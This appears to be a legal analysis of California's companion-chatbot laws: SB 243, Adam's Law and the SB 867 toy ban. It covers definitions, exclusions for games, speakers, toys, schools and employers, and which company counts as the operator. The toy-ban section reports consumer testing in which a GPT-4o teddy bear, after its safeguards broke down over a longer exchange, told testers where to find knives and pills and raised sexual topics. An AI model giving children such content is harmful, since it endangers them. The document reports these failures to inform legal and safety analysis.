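The second version can remember things from one session to the next. But remembering that a pupil struggles with fractions is more like keeping a teacher's notes than having a relationship, and in 2025 the committee's staff did not think that even a mock job interview would typically meet a social need. If the first version had been willing to chat about anything, it would have resembled a general assistant without memory, whose status is unsettled. Adding memory would then probably have brought it within the definition, even before it had a name or a personality.

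The persona is the change most likely to make Pip a companion chatbot. Pip still teaches fractions, but it now asks how the child's day went and, because it has memory, can ask the next day whether things got better. A lonely child could easily come back for that. Adding only a cartoon owl and a name to the old chatbot would matter much less, since these are anthropomorphic features but do not meet a social need. The company could avoid most of the risk by keeping the owl and leaving out the questions about the child's life.

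Push notifications would not make an ordinary tool a companion, since a calendar sends them too. They are useful evidence in a doubtful case, because a chatbot that gets in touch first behaves more like a friend. The committee's staff mention notifications as one way in which companion apps extend interactions. Once Pip is a companion chatbot, the law's default settings for children apply to its notifications. The company must also take reasonable measures against messages that suggest the child needs to return frequently, which could include many cheerful reminders from a lonely owl. (The same default applies to Pip's memory, though turning memory off for children does not take a chatbot outside the definition.)

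Under Adam's Law, an update is a "substantial modification" if it "materially changes" a companion chatbot's "functionality or performance". That definition describes changes to a product that is already a companion chatbot. When the helper first becomes one, it is better treated as new, and the assessment should cover the whole product, including the memory the company added earlier without an assessment. From 2029, a newly covered chatbot also needs an audit before its release, unless the operator is small enough to be exempt.

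The notifications update an existing companion chatbot and probably change its functionality materially, because Pip can now start a conversation. The company could argue that a feature turned off by default changes little for children, but a parent can switch it on, and the assessment is supposed to cover what happens then. A further audit is necessary before this release only if the assessment shows an increased risk to children. Fixing an algebra error or changing the owl's colour would not count as a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying model might well count even if the interface stayed the same, because the definition includes "performance".

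Under the same rule, a chatbot already available on 1 July 2027, such as My AI, would apparently not need an assessment on that date if it had not changed. The exemption is unlikely to last long, because companies often update their models.

### Unpredictability and redesign

The homework example also shows why companies dislike a line based on features. No single update clearly makes the product a companion chatbot, and two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the second version is one. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that compliance with SB 243 may depend on subjective judgements, such as when repeated interactions amount to a relationship. Law firms already interpret the law's wording differently. Perkins Coie calls the law's focus narrow, while ZwillGen presumes that the definition is meant to cover most general-purpose language models. A product's status may even change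 without a deliberate decision, because a better model can make a stilted assistant more companionable. Bass, Berry & Sims expects more chatbots to meet the definition as their abilities grow.

Critics could add that the line gives companies a reason to redesign their chatbots to avoid coverage. A company might shorten a chatbot's memory, make its tone less expressive, or have the app send the reminders instead of the character.

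Much of that redesign would be welcome. If a company removes Pip's questions about the child's day to stay outside the law, the child loses a possible source of emotional dependence, which is roughly the purpose of the law. The redesign is a problem when a company removes a sign of companionship but keeps the attraction, for example with a memory that lasts just long enough to bring a child back every afternoon. The words "capable of" help in such cases because a court can look at what the chatbot still does for a child.

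The reply on unpredictability is less complete. A test based on marketing or type of company would be easier to apply, but it would match the risk poorly. It could exempt My AI because Snapchat is mainly a messaging service, although a child who confides in My AI faces the same danger as one who confides in a separate companion app. A rule that covered every feature of a company with one companion chatbot would require crisis protocols for photo filters. A test based on features avoids both problems, but it leaves companies with products like the second homework helper unsure whether the law covers them until a court rules. The Legislature could have reduced that uncertainty by defining "social needs" or specifying how much memory makes a relationship, but it did neither.

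## Video game characters, smart speakers and AI toys

Section 22601 has exclusions for video game characters and smart speakers, but both have strict conditions that products built on large language models will struggle to meet. Conversational toys have no exclusion of their own. From January 2027 until 2031, California bans the sale of toys that contain companion chatbots.

### The video game exclusion

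In the final text of SB 243, LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), a bot in a game must meet four conditions to fall outside the definition:

- it is "a feature of a video game";
- it "is limited to replies related to the video game";
- it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct";
- it also cannot "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video game".

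An assistant that a console maker offers across all its games does not meet the first condition, because it is not a feature of any one game. A game played entirely by voice would not count as a video game, because the statute defines a video game as one played on a device with its own monitor, or with a television or computer monitor.

The third condition raises a problem for games with serious plots. Suppose the hero is a soldier with post-traumatic stress, and a player asks him about his nightmares. His answer would be about both the game and mental health. The developer could argue that the phrase "other topics unrelated" means the sensitive subjects are prohibited only when they, too, are unrelated to the game. That is a fair argument, but the words "cannot discuss" come with no exception, so a cautious developer would assume that this character does not qualify.

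### Fortnite's Darth Vader

In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite*. Players could recruit the character to their team and talk to it aloud. Google's Gemini model generated the replies, and ElevenLabs software voiced them in a recreation of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic quickly released a fix. Neither California law was in force at the time, so the character is only a hypothetical test of their wording.

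The Darth Vader character was plainly a feature of a video game, but the second condition is harder to meet because instructions to talk like a Sith Lord restrict the style of a language model's replies much more than their subject. If a player asks how to handle a quarrel with a friend and the character recommends crushing the friend's spirit, the reply is in character but unrelated to *Fortnite*.

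Swearing is not one of the listed subjects, so the incident would not by itself have disqualified the character from the exclusion. But it shows that players could get replies Epic had not intended. If Epic released the same character today, the character would probably not qualify unless Epic could show much tighter control over what it discussed.

Even if the exclusion did not cover it, the character would count as a companion chatbot only if it met the main definition. It had a human-like voice and adaptive replies, but players are unlikely to confide in a contemptuous villain who joins them for one match. If the character forgot each player when the match ended, whether it qualified would depend on the meaning of "including by", which is unsettled.

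A friendlier squadmate that remembered earlier matches and asked how the player's exam had gone would come much closer to meeting the definition of a companion chatbot. Neither it nor a talking pet in Meta's Waddle World that chatted with a child about school would qualify for the video game exclusion.

### Why "cannot" is hard to satisfy

A large language model can generate a reply to almost anything a person types or says. Developers restrict it through training, written instructions and filters that block certain words or subjects. This makes unwanted replies less likely, but the model can still produce them, and a determined player may get around these measures.

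The best evidence comes from toys, which use the same kind of model. The consumer group U.S. PIRG tested four chatbot toys in 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). One of them, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and introduced sexual ideas of its own into a conversation about kink. The bear's safeguards held at first but broke down over a longer exchange, according to Hinduja's *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). A developer who tested a game character for five minutes could easily miss the same failure.

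A developer would have difficulty arguing that "cannot" means only that it has taken sensible precautions. Elsewhere, SB 243 originally required operators to take "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing sexual material for known minors, so the drafters knew how to ask for precautions but chose a stronger word for games.

On the other hand, if "cannot" means that no player could ever get the character off its subject, hardly any character built on a language model would qualify for the exclusion. Characters with a fixed script would, but most of them don't give adaptive responses and so never needed an exclusion. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision with almost no effect, so a judge might choose a standard in between, such as whether the character stays on its subject when an ordinary, persistent player spends an hour trying to change the subject.

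The safest design lets the model choose only among lines that a writer has approved. The character can respond to what the player says, but it cannot discuss self-harm if none of the lines are about it. If a player mentions suicide, the game could show a fixed notice with a crisis number, which would be hard to describe as the character discussing the topic.

### The voice device exclusion

The last exclusion also has several parts. The product must:

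- be a "stand-alone consumer electronic device";
- function as "a speaker and voice command interface";
- act as "a voice-activated virtual ...";
- not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions";
- not "generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

"Stand-alone" probably means that the device is a separate piece of equipment, so the exclusion wouldn't cover a phone app or a website. It can't mean that the device works without the internet, since ordinary smart speakers send requests to a company's servers. The reference to emotional responses presumably concerns only what the assistant itself says. If it covered everything the speaker plays, a device would lose the exclusion by playing a sad song.

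An older, command-based assistant fits these conditions fairly well. It sets timers, reads out the weather and plays music, mostly in response to separate requests. It might tell a joke, but it would be hard to confide in, and it probably falls outside the main definition anyway. However, Children Now, the charity that sponsored California's toy bill, cited studies from 2017 and 2019 in which children treated voice assistants as something like people and sometimes relied on them for emotional interaction. Those studies predate the current assistants, so even an older speaker may not be completely safe.

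Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models to hold open-ended conversations and can remember what people tell it about themselves and their families. In October 2025, Google began replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home, which offers a mode for continuous conversation. Both can probably meet social needs for the same reasons as ChatGPT. Whether either qualifies for the exclusion depends mainly on what it retains between conversations and how it responds to personal matters. If a user can tell Alexa+ about a bereavement and return to the subject days later, Amazon will find it hard to argue that the speaker does not sustain a relationship.

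A court would more likely consider what the speaker does when people use it as Amazon offers it than how each owner uses it. Amazon could argue that most households use their speakers for timers and music, but the exclusion describes a device. If it depended on each owner's habits, identical speakers in neighbouring houses would have different legal status.

The place where people use an assistant matters too:

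| Assistant | Could the voice device exclusion apply? | Companion chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Command-based Alexa or Google Assistant on a speaker | Yes | Probably not, even without the exclusion |
| Alexa+ or Gemini for Home on a speaker | Only if it meets both conditions on relationships and emotion | Probably |
| Alexa+ in a phone app or on a website | No | Probably |
| Command-based Siri on an iPhone | No | Probably not, because it falls outside the main definition |

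If Alexa+ shares its memory between the speaker and the app, the exclusion becomes harder to claim even for the speaker, because a user can start a conversation on it and continue on a phone.

The exclusion for voice assistants has conditions on relationships and emotional responses, but many summaries leave them out. Bass, Berry & Sims write that devices which process voice commands, "such as digital assistants", are not covered, and the Future of Privacy Forum also omits the conditions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quote the exclusion in full but a few pages later shorten it to "standalone voice-activated devices". Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) is more accurate because it keeps the conditions. The shorter version did little harm when most speakers only followed commands,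 but it is now a poor guide to Alexa+. It was never right for Siri on a phone, whose coverage depends on the main definition.

If a smart speaker's assistant is a companion chatbot, Adam's Law will be awkward to apply when a household shares the speaker, because the adult who set it up may not be the person talking to it. The operator would have to distinguish children from parents, perhaps by voice, or apply the child settings, including the two-hour daily limit, to the whole household.

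### Whether any exclusion fits a toy

A talking teddy bear doesn't fit any of the three exclusions. Play is not one of the listed business uses, and a bear without a screen is not a video game. The voice device exclusion comes closest, because the bear contains a speaker and responds to speech. But few people would call the bear a virtual assistant, and a toy sold as a child's friend is likely to stir the child's emotions.

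A doll that plays one of ten recorded phrases when a child squeezes it does not meet the main definition, because its responses are not adaptive. Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that Mattel released in 2015, is a harder case. It sent a recording of the child's speech to a server, which used the words to choose the most relevant of thousands of scripted lines. It could also store details and refer to them weeks later, according to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Although its lines were scripted, the doll adapted its replies and could return to an earlier conversation, so it might well count as a companion chatbot if Mattel sold it today.

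The case for excluding toys built on language models from the definition is much weaker. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes AI toys as internet-connected products with voice-based chatbots, and classes the three it tested, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, as companion toys. A toy that does not retain any conversations would still raise the "including by" question. Its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship, although a three-year-old may feel attached to a toy that has no memory.

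### The toy ban

Newsom signed SB 867, Senator Padilla's bill on AI toys, on the same day as Adam's Law. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making, selling, or possessing with intent to sell a toy "that includes a companion chatbot". The bill sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, and it expires on 1 January 2031.

SB 867 also settles a doubt about Adam's Law. It amends section 22601, from which Adam's Law takes its product definition, but it leaves the definition of a companion chatbot and all three exclusions as they were. The substantive addition is a definition of "toy", which changed considerably as the bill progressed:

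- The first draft, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025), covered products that the manufacturer designed or intended for play by children aged 12 or under.
- The version before the Assembly committee in June 2026 raised the limit to all children under 18.
- The enacted version covers any "physical product" that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with.

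The word "physical" keeps apps and downloaded games out of the ban. It also partly addresses a complaint from the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that opposed the bill, that "toy" could extend well beyond children's products. The word "marketed" broadens the ban, since a company that advertises its robot to ten-year-olds would have trouble avoiding the ban by calling the robot a gadget for adults. The age limit needs checking against the statute, because the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* gives it as 16 in two places and 18 in another.

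SB 867's ban strengthens the case that the voice device exclusion does not cover talking toys. The bill uses the definition in section 22601, including its exclusions. If a bear with a microphone and speaker counted as an excluded voice device, the ban would miss many of the products legislators had in mind, including the teddy bears Padilla mentions in his statement supporting the bill.

A company could sell a toy bear that doesn't talk on its own, offer a separate chatbot app that speaks through it, and argue that the toy does not "include" a chatbot. That argument should fail if the company designs and sells the two as a pair, but it is stronger if the bear is a wireless speaker that works with any app. A toy should still count as including a chatbot if the chatbot runs on a remote server, since most such toys work that way.

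Anyone injured by a violation can sue under section 22605, which already applies to SB 243. The California Retailers Association asked legislators to make retailers liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the enacted text contains no such condition. A retailer could therefore be liable for a toy whose chatbot it had never tested.

Amazon has already removed many of these toys. The campaign group Fairplay says the removals included products from Miko, Curio and Contixo, while AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). Amazon said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. More than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon to stop selling the toys, so the removals can't be credited to California's ban alone. New York has also passed a five-year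 ban on chatbot toys for children aged 12 or under (GeekRadar, *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February*, 2026).

Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against SB 867 because researchers know very little about AI toys and a four-year ban would keep them from learning more. He thinks scrutiny works better, and notes that FoloToy withdrew Kumma and carried out a safety audit after PIRG published its findings. That is a good example, but only of one company. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that when PIRG tested AI toys again in 2026, some would discuss sex or explain how to light a match. These tests show what researchers could get particular toys to say, but not how often a child would hear it.

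### Where Adam's Law still applies to toys

Adam's Law has no exemption for toys. While the bill was pending, The Toy Association told manufacturers in its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* that the bill would apply "across all sectors". The law will matter most for products that the ban does not cover.

SB 867 doesn't prohibit a company from keeping chatbots running in toys that families already own, but a company that does so is still making a companion chatbot available to users in California. From July 2027, it will have to provide the child safeguards, including the crisis protocol and the one-hour limit on each session. If the toy maker licenses its model from another company, as FoloToy did, there may be more than one operator. The maker of a bear for three-year-olds can't reduce its duties by claiming to run an adults-only service, because it can't plausibly exclude children.

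The ban does not apply to products for people aged 16 and over, such as a desktop robot sold to adults as a companion. The robot's operator must still determine its users' ages or give everyone the child protections. If the operator lets 16-year-olds use the robot, it owes them the same safeguards as the operator of a chatbot on a phone.

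## Chatbots provided by schools, colleges and employers

Adam's Law has two exclusions, one for colleges and one for workplaces, that depend on who provides a chatbot and for whom, regardless of what the chatbot can do. Both are in section 21810.5(j)(2) and take the provider out of the definition of "operator", so it does not even have to determine its users' ages. The product is still a companion chatbot if it meets the definition in section 22601, which matters for SB 243 and for any vendor behind the product. Primary and secondary schools have no exclusion.

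### From "employer" to "entity"

Neither exclusion was in the spring drafts. The April version of SB 1119 defined an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary. The April version of AB 2023, a nearly identical Assembly bill, did the same, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). Eight days after that committee's hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) attributed both exclusions to "recent amendments". SB 1119 included both by 25 June, and the workplace exclusion changed again before the bill passed.

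| Version of SB 1119 | College exclusion | Workplace exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2026 | None | None |
| 25 June 2026 | A postsecondary institution offering a chatbot exclusively for educational settings | "An employer that makes" one available exclusively to "employees" for workplace settings |
| Enacted | Same | "An entity when making" one available exclusively to "employees, contractors, or other personnel" for workplace settings |

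The longer list of people makes the exclusion much easier to use. Suppose an animal shelter gives its staff and a 15-year-old volunteer access to an office chatbot. The volunteer is not an employee, so under the June wording the shelter would no longer have been offering the chatbot "exclusively to employees", and it could have lost the exclusion for everyone. Under the longer list, she probably counts as "other personnel". "Entity" also covers an organisation with no employees, such as a club run by volunteers.

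The word "when" in the enacted law limits the exclusion to the times an entity is providing a chatbot to personnel. Read literally, the June draft excluded any employer that had a staff-only companion chatbot, so a company that also ran a public one could have argued that it was not an operator at all. Under the enacted wording, OpenAI does not become an operator by giving its own staff ChatGPT for their work, but it is an operator when it offers ChatGPT to the public.

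### The 17-year-old intern

If an accounting firm gives its staff a general assistant, it has no duties under Adam's Law to a 17-year-old summer intern who uses it. The intern is a child under the statute, but he is also personnel, whether or not the firm pays him, and the exclusion has no age limit. The firm does not have to stop him after two hours or ask his parents whether the assistant may remember his work from the previous week.

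To qualify for the exclusion, the assistant must be available only to personnel and must be for use "in workplace settings". If the firm lets employees share their accounts with their families, it fails the first condition. If it tells staff to use the assistant for anything they like, at home as well as at work, it risks failing the second.

The statute doesn't define "workplace setting". The phrase more likely refers to use for work than to a building, because otherwise an employee who used the chatbot while working from home would put her employer in breach. An employer also shouldn't lose the exclusion because an intern once tells the assistant about a break-up. The wording concerns how the entity makes the chatbot available, and every companion chatbot is by definition capable of that kind of conversation. If one such conversation were enough, no employer could rely on the exclusion.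 A firm that knew its interns confided in the assistant every evening, and did nothing about it, would have a harder time saying that it provided the assistant only for work.

### Alumni, staff and summer students

The college exclusion requires the chatbot's use to be educational but doesn't restrict who can use it. A university can therefore open its study assistant to visiting students, or to 15-year-olds on a summer course, without losing the exclusion. The university then owes the 15-year-olds none of the law's protections, although their own school would owe them those protections if it operated the same assistant.

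Alumni are a harder case. A graduate who takes an evening course is still using the assistant in an educational setting, but one who uses it to plan a holiday is not. If the university offers alumni general access, it no longer makes the chatbot available "exclusively" for educational settings, and on a literal reading the university loses the exclusion for its current students too. Any 17-year-old first-year students would then be child users with default settings that only a parent could change. The simplest precaution is to give alumni a separate service with its own terms and age checks.

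A single licence for the whole campus raises a similar difficulty. Students use the assistant for coursework, but the payroll office also uses it for payroll, which the education exclusion does not cover. The workplace exclusion does not cover the students' use because they are not personnel. A court would be unlikely to hold that a university loses both exclusions because it needed both, and the university could strengthen its case by setting up staff and student access separately.

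It is more doubtful that "educational settings" includes a chatbot that a university offers for students' wellbeing. The chatbot is on campus and for students, but its purpose is emotional support, so the term would have to mean something like "anything a college does" to cover it.

The college exclusion also lacks the word "when". Taken literally, it excludes any institution that has an education-only companion chatbot, so a college with a study assistant could claim an exemption for a separate companion app it offered to the public. The workplace exclusion gives that argument some support, since the drafters evidently knew how to limit an exclusion to one activity. But that reading would let any college escape the law by adding a study bot, so a court would probably apply the exclusion to each chatbot separately.

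### Vendors that sell to colleges and employers

Most colleges and employers will buy a chatbot from a technology company, and the exclusions do not clearly cover that company. The college exclusion covers "a postsecondary educational institution", and a software vendor isn't one. If the vendor also makes the chatbot available to students, it may owe a 17-year-old undergraduate every child safeguard, including the two-hour limit, even though the university owes her none.

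The vendor of an office assistant has a better argument because the wording changed from "employer" to "entity". A vendor is an entity, and the provision refers to "employees, contractors, or other personnel" without saying whose. A company that sells an assistant only to businesses, for their staff to use at work, could therefore argue that it meets every term of the exclusion. Eichen and Leong read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering employers that provide a chatbot to "their own personnel". That is the more natural reading, since personnel always belong to some organisation. The committee analyses don't help, because they predate the change. The drafters may have made the change only to include charities and partnerships.

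The vendor has a fair point on policy, because applying children's time limits to accountants protects very few people. Until a court agrees with the vendor, it could determine users' ages and exclude anyone under 18. That would leave it with few duties, but the intern could no longer use the chatbot. The vendor could also argue that the employer, not the vendor, makes the chatbot available. The same issue arises for any app built on another company's model.

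### Whether a school tutoring bot is a companion chatbot

"Postsecondary" means after secondary school, so the college exclusion does not cover high schools. The difference makes sense because most college students are adults, while school pupils are the children the law is meant to protect. Without the exclusion, schools first have to determine whether a product meets the definition of a companion chatbot.

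The educational purpose of Khanmigo, a tutoring bot from the non-profit Khan Academy, does not exempt it, because the definition depends on what a chatbot does and teaching is not among the business uses that section 22601 excludes. (The productivity exclusion might cover a tutor that only explained source material.) But patient, human-like conversation about algebra is not enough to make it a companion. The best test is how it responds when a pupil types that nobody sat with her at lunch. If it responds kindly, suggests talking to a trusted adult and goes back to the algebra, it probably falls outside the definition. It is probably a companion if it will discuss her loneliness for half an hour and can return to the subject the next day. A tutor that acts as a mentor over a whole school year might also be one.

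A general assistant that a district licenses for its pupils is easier to classify. If it is essentially ChatGPT or Gemini with a school login, it very probably meets the definition for the same reasons as the public version. Stronger filters and a contract that restricts it to schoolwork would weaken that conclusion only if they changed what the assistant could do.

### The district, the vendor or both

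If the product is a companion chatbot, the vendor is a more obvious operator than the school district. The vendor runs the service that pupils talk to, and many of the duties, such as assessing the risks of the product's design and testing the interface with children and parents, require control over the product. A district that had only bought the software could not do much of this.

But a district also makes the chatbot available in the ordinary sense of the words. It chooses the product, creates the accounts and may decide which features are on. An 11-year-old who could not have signed up alone has access only because of the district. The definition does not limit a chatbot to one operator, so the district and the company that supplies the chatbot could both qualify.

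A public school district could argue, as a private school could not, that it is not an operator, because an operator must be a "person" and courts sometimes read that word to exclude government bodies. Section 5 of the act, in the text at GovBuddy, is slight evidence that legislators did not expect districts to bear the cost of compliance. California must reimburse local agencies and school districts for certain costs it imposes on them, but section 5 denies reimbursement on the ground that their only possible costs come from the act's changes to criminal law. If districts were operators, they would also have to pay for risk assessments and safeguards.

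That is weak evidence, since the clause looks like standard wording for a bill that creates a crime. The college exclusion suggests that public bodies can be operators, because it does not distinguish public colleges from private ones, and public colleges would have had little need for an exclusion if no public body could be an operator. A district would be unwise to rely on the defence, and should at least require its vendor to provide the safeguards.

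### What the safeguards would mean in a classroom

Because only a parent can change the default settings, a teacher cannot extend a session beyond an hour for a long practical class, and the district cannot consent for 500 families. Parents can also disable access for a child under 16, so a teacher who builds a lesson around the assistant may need another version of the lesson for some pupils.

If the vendor is the operator, an hour of use in class and an hour for homework use up the default two-hour daily limit, and time on the vendor's consumer app should count toward it as well. The default settings also turn off push notifications, including reminders that an essay is due.

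A school's usual response to a crisis may also be insufficient. If the operator determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Alerting the school counsellor is sensible, but it does not replace either step under the statute. The operator of a tutoring chatbot must also take reasonable measures against praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

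The rule on memory is more accommodating. Persistent conversational memory does not include information needed to enable "user preferences, including, but not limited to, educational settings". The phrase seems to mean something different here from what it means in the college exclusion. There it refers to the circumstances in which people use a chatbot, but beside "preferences" and "device configuration" it more likely refers to settings in the software, such as a pupil's year group or reading level. (A vendor could argue that it means classrooms in both places, and so permits memory for whatever a class needs, but that would nearly abolish the default for schools.)

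The distinction matters most for pupils under 16, for whom memory is off by default:

| What the tutor keeps about a 13-year-old | Allowed with memory off? |
|---|---|
| Year group, language and reading level | Yes, as preferences |
| A score showing that she is weak on fractions | Probably |
| Last week's conversation about fractions, for use in the next lesson | No |
| Her statement that a classmate is hurting her | Only as far as her safety requires |

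The score is the most useful item for a tutor, but its legal status is the least certain. It is not exactly a preference, though the tutor could store it as a difficulty setting. The June definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, covered the use of "information or analysis from prior conversations", which would have included a score worked out from earlier chats. The enacted definition covers only the "incorporation of prior conversations", so a bare score now seems to fall outside it. A paragraph of notes on how the pupil felt about her mistakes would be much closer to the conversation itself. The memory rule is looser for pupils aged 16 and 17.

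### What school bodies said

Los Angeles Unified School District supported both bills. In the statement on AB 2023 that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed, the district wrote that "unregulated chatbots pose significant risks to vulnerable users such as children", who may trust a chatbot's advice because the chatbot seems human. It endorsed the one-hour and two-hour limits and welcomed outside oversight. The statement does not mention chatbots that a district itself provides, and contains no request to exempt them. Perhaps the district expected vendors to carry the duties, or did not think of classroom tools as companions. Its support is poor evidence that schools are exempt, because the limits it endorsed have no exception for lessons.

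The Alameda County Office of Education also supported the bills. CFT, a union of educators and other school staff, wanted SB 1119 to also prohibit companies from programming companion chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship with children". The enacted law addresses simulated romance and emotional reliance, but it still allows a tutoring chatbot to have a friendly manner.

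### What remains under SB 243

SB 243 has no exclusion for colleges or employers. The exclusions in Adam's Law do not apply to it, because section 21810.5 defines its terms only "as used in this chapter". The Legislature amended SB 243's section 22602 in the same act but did not add matching exclusions.

A university or employer that runs a companion chatbot platform may therefore still have to meet all of SB 243's remaining duties, including the yearly report to the Office of Suicide Prevention. An accounting firm with an office assistant, for example, could avoid these duties by showing that the assistant is used only for internal research or another excluded business purpose, or that the vendor runs the platform.

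Together, the two laws also leave some 17-year-olds with less protection than they have now. During 2026, a college that operates a companion chatbot platform has extra duties under SB 243, such as providing break reminders, toward any student it knows is a minor. Adam's Law repeals those duties in January 2027, and its own safeguards will not bind the college or the intern's employer. Unless the vendor must provide the new safeguards to these students and interns, they will have only the protections that SB 243 gives to adults.

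## Apps built on another company's model: who is the operator

A companion app often depends on several companies. Suppose a start-up in San Francisco releases an app in which people chat with characters. The start-up rents its language model from a large AI lab, runs its software on a cloud company's servers and distributes the app through an app store. The app's users write the characters. A hobbyist in Fresno has published a popular one, a lighthouse keeper called Silas. A 15-year-old in Oakland chats with Silas most evenings.

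Adam's Law defines an operator as "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". The start-up is certainly an operator. The other four parties probably aren't, although each contributed something and so makes Silas available to her in a loose sense, and the definition doesn't expressly exclude any of them. The laboratory's position depends on how much of the finished product it supplies.

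| Party | What it contributes | Operator under SB 243? | Operator under Adam's Law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The app, accounts, memory and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory | The rented model | Probably not | Probably not, unless it supplies most of the finished chatbot |
| Cloud host | Computers | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| App store | Distribution and an age signal | Probably not | Probably not |
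| Character's author | Silas's name, personality and backstory | No | Probably not, but the wording leaves room for argument |

### The start-up and the laboratory

Lawyers generally treat the company that offers a chatbot to the public as its operator. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Chatbot laws*, a survey of state laws as of June, that this company is responsible "regardless of underlying large language model or provider". On this reading, the start-up can't defend itself by pointing out that the laboratory's model wrote Silas's replies.

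The start-up is an operator, but the laboratory may also be one. The definition covers "a person" who makes a chatbot available, and more than one person can make the same chatbot available. Bass, Berry & Sims wrote that SB 243 affects "not just developers of chatbots" but anyone who offers one to users, which assumes that developers are covered too, though the firm may have meant only developers of finished chatbots. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used "developers" and "operators" interchangeably when they summarised SB 1119, so their analysis doesn't help distinguish the two.

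A lawyer for the girl's family could argue that the laboratory controls much of what she reads. It trained the model, can update it and can end the start-up's access to it. Operators must take measures against certain outputs, and some of these, such as excessive flattery, depend heavily on training. The laboratory also has the money and expertise to evaluate the model properly, while a two-person start-up may have no money to pay damages.

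But an operator has to make a *companion chatbot* available to a *user*. The laboratory rents a component to its customer, the start-up, which supplies the memory of earlier chats and the screen on which the girl types. Most current models accept ordinary sentences and could act as companions without these additions, as the family could argue, but the girl can reach this one only through the start-up's app.

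The duties in Adam's Law also fit the start-up much better than the laboratory. An operator must link parents' accounts to children's, limit the length of sessions and test its interface with families, and the laboratory can do none of this in someone else's app. In the text at GovBuddy, the daily limit covers all of an operator's companion chatbots together. If the laboratory were the operator of every companion built on its model, it would have to recognise the same child in dozens of competing apps and add up the child's hours, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

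Determining the girl's age raises a similar problem. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, the start-up receives an age signal from her phone, but it may not share the signal with a third party for a purpose the Act does not require (GovBuddy). The Act doesn't seem to require sharing it to help a laboratory comply with Adam's Law, so the laboratory would have to find another way to determine her age or treat every user of the app as a child.

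These arguments weaken as the laboratory does more. If it sold a ready-made companion with a persona, memory, accounts and a chat window, and the start-up added only a logo, the laboratory would supply the whole chatbot and control most of the settings. A court could then reasonably call both companies operators. The laboratory is also the operator of any companion chatbot it offers directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

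### What the start-up has to ask of the laboratory

As an operator, the start-up depends on a model it doesn't control. If the laboratory replaces the model without warning, Silas may become warmer, more flattering or easier to draw into romance. That could well be a substantial modification that needs a new risk assessment, so the start-up could be in breach before anyone there notices the change. It should rent a fixed version of the model if it can, or get the laboratory to promise notice of updates.

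The start-up also has to control what happens to the conversations. Section 21813 limits the use and sharing of a child's personal information to a few purposes, such as providing the service the child asked for. Sending the girl's messages to the laboratory so that the model can answer them fits that purpose. Letting the laboratory train its next model on the messages probably doesn't, so the start-up needs a contract that forbids it.

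### The cloud host and the app store

The cloud host is the easiest party to rule out as an operator, because it rents out computers, may not know what runs on them and has no dealings with the girl. If supplying computers were enough to make it an operator, her internet provider and electricity company would be operators too. A cloud company that also rents out language models is in the same position as the laboratory when it does so, and one that offers finished companion characters may be an operator.

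The app store is a harder case because people describe an app as "available" in a store, and the store reviews the app before listing it and can remove it. But the store offers the start-up's software for download and doesn't run the chatbot, so it couldn't turn off Silas's memory or connect the girl to a crisis line.

The Digital Age Assurance Act, on which Adam's Law relies, treats the app store and the app's developer as separate parties. The store must pass on the age signal, and the developer must use it to comply with other laws. If a store makes a good-faith effort to comply, the amended Act also protects it from liability for "any conduct by a developer" that receives a signal. A store could argue that this protection covers a developer's breach of Adam's Law, but a court might limit it to claims under the Act itself.

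The toy ban that Newsom signed on the same day prohibits selling toys with companion chatbots, so the Legislature knew how to write a rule for retailers. Adam's Law has no such wording. An app store owner would still be the operator of its own companion chatbot, even if it distributed it through that store.

### What dropping "platform" changes

Under SB 243, only someone who provides a companion chatbot *platform* is an operator. The start-up provides one, but the hobbyist who wrote Silas plainly doesn't. Adam's Law leaves out the word "platform", which makes two groups easier to treat as operators.

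Suppose a developer in Sacramento runs a single companion chatbot, Juniper, inside another company's messaging app. Under SB 243, the developer could argue that the messaging app is the platform and that Juniper is only a chatbot on it. Someone who offers one chatbot on a website could make a weaker version of this argument, because LegiScan's text of SB 243 describes a platform as allowing users to engage with "companion chatbots", in the plural. Neither argument works under Adam's Law, because both people make a companion chatbot available. The messaging company might also be an operator, particularly if it promotes Juniper and controls the accounts people use to access it.

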